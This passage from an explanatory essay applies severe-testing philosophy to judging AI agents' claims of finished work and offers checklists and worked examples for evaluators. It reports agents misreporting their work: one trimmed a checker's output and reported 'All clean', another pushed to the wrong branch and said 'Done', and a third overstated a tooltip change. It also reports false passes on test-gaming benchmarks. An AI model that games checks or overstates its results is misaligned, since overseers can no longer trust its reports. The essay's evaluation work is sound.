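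Rubin is right that the formula has no term for a plan, but its result depends on the critics' background knowledge. In the example with 100 tasks, a pass on a single attempt has a Popperian severity of 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8. If the critics know that the agent had ten blind attempts, a pass was likely anyway, and the severity drops to 1 ÷ 0.83, or about 1.2. So a record of the attempts matters on Popper's account too. Popper could also count on rival scientists to retest a biased researcher's claim, but nobody is likely to retest an agent's report about an airline refund.

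Rubin would count only the tests that bear on the reported claim, which is a useful rule for agents. If an agent tries ten tasks once each, the other nine don't weaken a pass on the tenth, provided nobody picked the tenth because it passed. But if the agent tries one task ten times, all ten attempts bear on the claim that the task is done.

Rubin accepts that a precise plan can help with severity in Mayo's sense, but only if researchers aren't allowed to depart from it. Researchers often change an analysis because the data violate one of its assumptions. Each change may be sensible, but nobody knows how many different tests the procedure would use if it were repeated many times, so its error rate is unknown.

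The same difficulty arises when a fixed check turns out to be broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a hidden test that the old grading program couldn't install if the agent had edited a file that the test also changed. For this reason, 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 failed before the repair and none failed after it, although the agents' work hadn't changed. The check needed repair, but an evaluator who looks for broken checks only among failed runs will find only runs that were wrongly failed, and correcting those can only raise the score. Running the repaired check on all the runs, and on work with planted faults, would show whether it now passes wrong work as well.

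A record of all attempts lets a reader work out how severe the procedure was, though it doesn't make the check more severe. "Passed on the tenth attempt, after two changes to the tests" is much more informative than "passed". Somebody still has to read the record, and AI models do this unevenly. In *ImpossibleBench*, AI reviewers caught 86% to 89% of the false passes on the puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks.

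These remedies can be combined. The agent can use one set of tests as often as it likes while it works, and the evaluator can run a separate, unseen check once, after the agent finishes. In the example with useful feedback, a final check that passes all finished work and 10% of the remaining false passes would leave about one false pass among 91 accepted tasks, so about 99% of them would be done. But if the agent sees the result and may try again, the final check becomes another test it can retry.

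## Questions to ask of a passing result

People who receive a passing result usually didn't design the check and can't try it on a hundred known failures. They can still ask about it. Each of these nine questions is about one way a pass can mislead:

1. What exactly is claimed? "Done" can mean anything from "the command ran" to "the people who asked will accept the work". A good answer says what should now be different and where to look for it, such as "the database holds a $686 refund to the customer's card". If nobody can say, the pass supports only the claim that the check returned a pass.

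2. In what ways could the claim be false? Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, sort reasons for doubt into three kinds, using the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. Tweety may be a penguin, so the conclusion is false. Tweety may be a bat, so the evidence is wrong. Or Tweety may be too young to fly, so the evidence is right but isn't enough. For a refund, the money may have gone to the wrong card, the lookup may have read an old copy of the database, or the bank may later reject the payment. A good answer lists failures of each kind, including ones this agent has produced before. An empty list only shows that nobody has looked.

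3. Would this check have failed in each case? A good answer goes down the list and gives "yes", "no" or "unknown" for each failure. The pass is evidence only against the failures marked "yes".

4. Has anyone seen it fail on wrong work, or on no work at all? People often misjudge what a check would do, and running it on nothing is a cheap trial. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, because the right outcome there is an unchanged database. A good answer gives the share of faults caught, by kind. Without one, the severity is a guess.

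5. Did the check reach its target? The test program may have crashed early or tested an older version. A good answer is a log showing that the test itself ran on the version the agent delivered. Otherwise the result is unknown. *VeriCUA* (2026), a system for checking agents that operate computers, follows this rule and gives no verdict on a requirement if the recording holds no evidence about it.

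6. Who chose the check, and could the agent see it? Ideally, somebody else chose it before the agent started, and the agent saw neither the check nor its results. If the agent could see the check or wrote it, a severity figure measured under other conditions may be far too high, and somebody should inspect the work directly.

7. How many attempts did the agent make, and what did it leave out? Ten independent tries at a check with a 10% false pass rate give wrong work a 65% chance of passing. Missing output can mislead just as badly. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent cut a code checker's output down to "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean". A later run found a formatting error and showed that the same line can appear alongside error messages. A good answer is a complete log. Without one, it is safer to assume several attempts.

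8. Is there a second check with different weaknesses? Gardiner and Zaharatos (2022), in *The safe, the sensitive, and the severely tested*, imagine a wrestler who confirms her weight on a second set of scales, so that she can be misled only if both sets malfunction. That helps little if both have the same manufacturing fault. A good answer names a failure that the first check misses and the second catches. If nobody can name one, the second pass adds little.

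9. How often does this agent finish such tasks? A good answer is a success rate from audited runs of the same kind of task. If there is none, an evaluator can report the severity but should give only a wide range for the probability that the task is done.

### 225 tests and the wrong branch

In the pull-request case from Yang and colleagues' study, the agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong branch and reported "Done". The user had asked for an update to a particular pull request, so the claim is that this pull request now contains the merged code and has no conflicts. It could be false in at least three ways:

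| How "Done" could be false | Would the 225 tests have failed? | Would opening the pull request have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| The merged code is broken | Yes, if a test covers the broken part | Not reliably |
| The merged code isn't in the pull request | No | Yes |
| The pull request still has conflicts | No | Yes |

The tests had zero severity for the claim that the code had reached the pull request. The agent ran them before it pushed, so all 225 would have passed even if it had never pushed anything.

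The tests exercised the merged code, so they are some evidence that it works. The successful push shows only that some branch received the changes. No number of test runs could have detected this failure, whether or not the agent could see the tests.

Looking at the pull request was a second check with different weaknesses. It failed first when the user saw that the pull request still showed conflicts. It failed again after the agent pushed to the branch name it thought was right, because the pull request still didn't contain the new commit. It passed once the agent pushed to the contributor's own copy of the project, and the pull request pointed to the merged code and showed no conflicts. That pass is strong evidence, because the same check had just failed when the code was in the wrong place.

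Anyone can open the pull request in a few seconds, so it hardly matters here that nobody has published how often this agent finishes such tasks.

### Writing the verdict

A verdict should start with the strongest claim that passed a severe test and then list the claims that remain untested. If the 225 tests cover the provider code well, the agent could have written: "The merged code passes the 225 provider tests. I have not checked whether it has reached the pull request."

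Mayo (2021) argues in *Can Scientific Theories Be Warranted with Severity?* that when a theory passes its tests, the data support only the parts that the tests probed severely. An agent's report of "done" is like a whole theory, and the passing code is one part of it.

Yang and colleagues want each claim that a task is complete to state the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and whatever remains unverified. For the plugin that hung after passing a test with a stand-in for the real program, OpenCode, they suggest reporting that the stand-in test finished in 19 milliseconds and adding "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked".

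A correction to an overstated report can withdraw too much. One agent reported that it had added a tooltip in seven places, but one of them, a button on a chart, hadn't received it. A good correction still reports the six places that changed and flags the button. If evaluators penalize only false claims, agents can score well by claiming very little.

A correct "pass" or "fail" doesn't guarantee that the rest of a verdict is right. Gao gave two AI models the records of 16 checks and had them report the result and what it established. All 122 pass/fail labels they gave were correct, but 16 responses contained factual errors and another 11 overstated what the record showed.

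### An invented case that comes out well

In an invented case, a library asks an agent to convert 120,000 catalogue records from an old file format to a new one. The claim is that every row of the new file holds the same eight fields as the matching row of the old one. The staff list five ways the claim could be false: a missing row, cut-off text, garbled accents, a date with day and month swapped, and a code missing its leading zero.

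Before the agent starts, a programmer at the library writes a comparison program that reads both files and lists every mismatch. The agent never sees it. To test the program, the programmer copies 1,000 records that the library has already converted correctly and plants 300 errors in the copy, 60 of each kind. The program catches only 240. It misses every lost leading zero because it compares the codes as numbers, so 00451 equals 451. The programmer makes it compare the codes as text and plants 300 new errors, and it catches them all. It also rejects an empty file and finds no mismatches in the 1,000 correct records.

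Catching all 60 errors supports, with severity 0.95, the claim that the comparison misses fewer than 5% of errors of that kind. A conversion fails the check if the comparison catches even one wrong row, so if that claim is right, a conversion with any of these five errors would pass less than 5% of the time.

The agent works through the records once, and the library then runs the comparison once. The log shows 120,000 rows compared and no mismatches. It also records the file's checksum, a short code computed from the contents, which matches that of the file the library received, so the comparison ran on the right file.

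The programmer could have misread the old format in the same way as the agent, for instance by taking the editor column for the author column. The comparison would then pass a file full of wrong authors. So a librarian checks 100 random records from the new file against the books themselves, and all 100 are right. With severity 0.95, this supports only the claim that fewer than 3% of records are wrong, but a mixed-up column would affect far more than that.

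The library has audited 20 similar conversions by this agent and found 16 correct. If 80% of the agent's conversions are correct and 5% of the incorrect ones pass the comparison, a conversion that passes has about a 99% probability of being correct. Twenty is a small sample, but even if only 50% were correct, the probability would be 95%. Both probabilities assume that the five kinds of planted error cover the errors the agent is likely to make.

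The library's verdict could read:

> We compared all 120,000 rows with the original and found no differences in any of the eight fields. The same comparison caught all 300 errors we had planted, which were of five kinds. We also checked 100 random records against the books and found no errors. We have not tested whether the new catalogue software can load the file, or how well the comparison catches other kinds of error.

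### How much checking to pay for

The library's checks took perhaps two days of staff time, which would be far too much for a list of twenty books. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that the more serious a mistake would be, the surer people need to be before accepting a claim. For example, they should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

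It makes sense for an evaluator to report how strong the evidence is and let readers decide whether it is enough. Rudner points out that reporting a figure also means accepting that the figure is right, which is itself a decision about how much evidence is enough. But an evaluator can accept a severity figure of 95% without knowing how serious a mistake would be for each reader.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how stakes should affect checking, using the example of an agent that stored a shipping address sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably use the address unchecked to send routine printed documents, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable. The paper stresses that a check is worth making only if the result could change what the agent does next.

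They prove that, as the cost of a mistake rises, the best choice can move from going ahead, to checking first, to declining without checking. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the address is out of date. Declining to ship costs $20. A check costs $2 and gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, whether the address is right or wrong. These numbers are invented, and they give the following average costs:

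| Loss if the parcel goes to a wrong address | Ship without checking | Check, and ship only if it passes | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1.00 | $4.85 | $20 |
| $500 | $50.00 | $7.30 | $20 |
| $5,000 | $500.00 | $29.80 | $20 |

With $10 at stake, the check is useless because the agent should ship even if the check fails. The address would then have a 68% chance of being wrong, but the expected loss would be about $7, less than the $20 cost of declining. With $5,000 at stake, the check is useless because the agent should decline even if the check passes. The remaining 0.6% chance of a wrong address has an expected cost of about $29, more than the cost of declining. The check is worth running only if the possible loss is between about $51 and $3,040.

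A more severe check extends that range. One that gave the wrong answer only 0.1% of the time would be worth up to about $17 with $5,000 at stake, but about $5 with $500 at stake. The same arithmetic applies to a success report if "the work is wrong" replaces "the address is out of date" and "reject the work" replaces "decline".

Wang and colleagues built a program that chooses checks in this way. In a simulated environment, it spent 33.9% less on checking than a fixed policy with the same information. Neither approved any harmful actions, but both were cautious. The program allowed only 44% of proposed actions.

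*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) compares the added cost with the value of extra verified completions and the losses avoided by preventing false passes. For example, a better check that adds 50 cents per run and lowers false passes from 6% of runs to 1% pays for itself if a false pass costs more than $10, even without any extra verified completions.

A weak check is enough if a mistake would do little harm, or if somebody would notice it in time to undo it. Someone who asks an agent to draft an email and reads the draft before sending it needs no separate check. But being able to undo a mistake doesn't help if nobody notices it. The push to the wrong branch was easy to correct, but the user caught it only because they happened to look at the pull request.

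Most individual steps an agent takes can probably be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by agents running on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Claude made these classifications, and they cover only Anthropic's customers. The percentages also count single tool calls, and a task may take dozens, so the share of tasks with at least one irreversible step could be much higher.

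The timing of checks also matters. In the coding experiments reported in *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), the agent resolved 76.6% of tasks when checks were made only in the closing phase, covering 4% of its steps. It resolved 75.0% when every fifth step was checked, covering 21% of steps. Late checking therefore gave a similar result with about a fifth as many checks. An irreversible step, though, has to be checked before the agent takes it, even in the middle of a task.

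Stronger checks can take much more compute. *VeriCUA* makes tens of tool and model calls for each run it examines, about ten times as many as a single-call judge. One compromise is to run a simple check on every run and save the stronger one for high-stakes runs and a random sample of the rest. Evaluators can also use the random sample to estimate the base rate and the simple check's false pass rate.

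### The complaint that doubts never end

Somebody can always raise another doubt. Perhaps the library's comparison has a bug that none of the 300 planted errors revealed, or the log is wrong, or the librarian misread the books. If every doubt needed its own check, and every check raised new doubts, nobody could ever accept any work.

Goodenough and colleagues agree that doubts have no end in principle. In practice, they stop when no further doubt is credible and record the ones they haven't removed. Their example is a medical device with a keypad whose markings must not confuse anyone. They list six reasons to doubt that the markings are clear, and the evidence removes four, which they write as 4|6. The remaining doubts are that the people who tried the keypad may have been unusual, and that the conditions they used it in may have been too. Goodenough and colleagues care more about what these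 two doubts are than about the count, which is sensible because anyone could improve the count by adding trivial doubts and removing them.

Mayo rules out doubts that rest on a "rigged" alternative, meaning a rival theory that by definition fits any result the claim passes. Like Roberts, the philosopher Alan Chalmers appealed to unknown rival theories, which Mayo considers rigged, and he concluded that no general claim can pass a severe test. Anyone who accepted this objection would have to reject every true claim too, however thoroughly people had tested it. Mayo adds that high severity "never demanded infallibility". For an agent, the equivalent doubt is that it may have fooled every possible check in some undetectable way. That doubt applies equally to every pass, so it is no reason to distrust one pass more than another.

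A specific doubt, such as "The agent may have pushed to the wrong repository", deserves more attention because somebody can check it. On Gardiner and Zaharatos's account, evidence has to rule out only the relevant ways of being wrong, roughly those that could easily have happened. A record of an agent's past failures helps to identify these, although it won't include kinds of failure that have never occurred. Even a relevant doubt isn't worth investigating if the answer wouldn't change what anyone does.

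Some doubts concern what happens after the evaluator has finished. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes a separate category for doubts about outside conditions that a developer can't control, and mentions monitoring a system in use as one way to manage those doubts. The library could keep its old files until the staff have used the new catalogue for a few months, and ask them to report any record that looks wrong. If the agent made a kind of error that nobody thought to plant, the library could still repair it.
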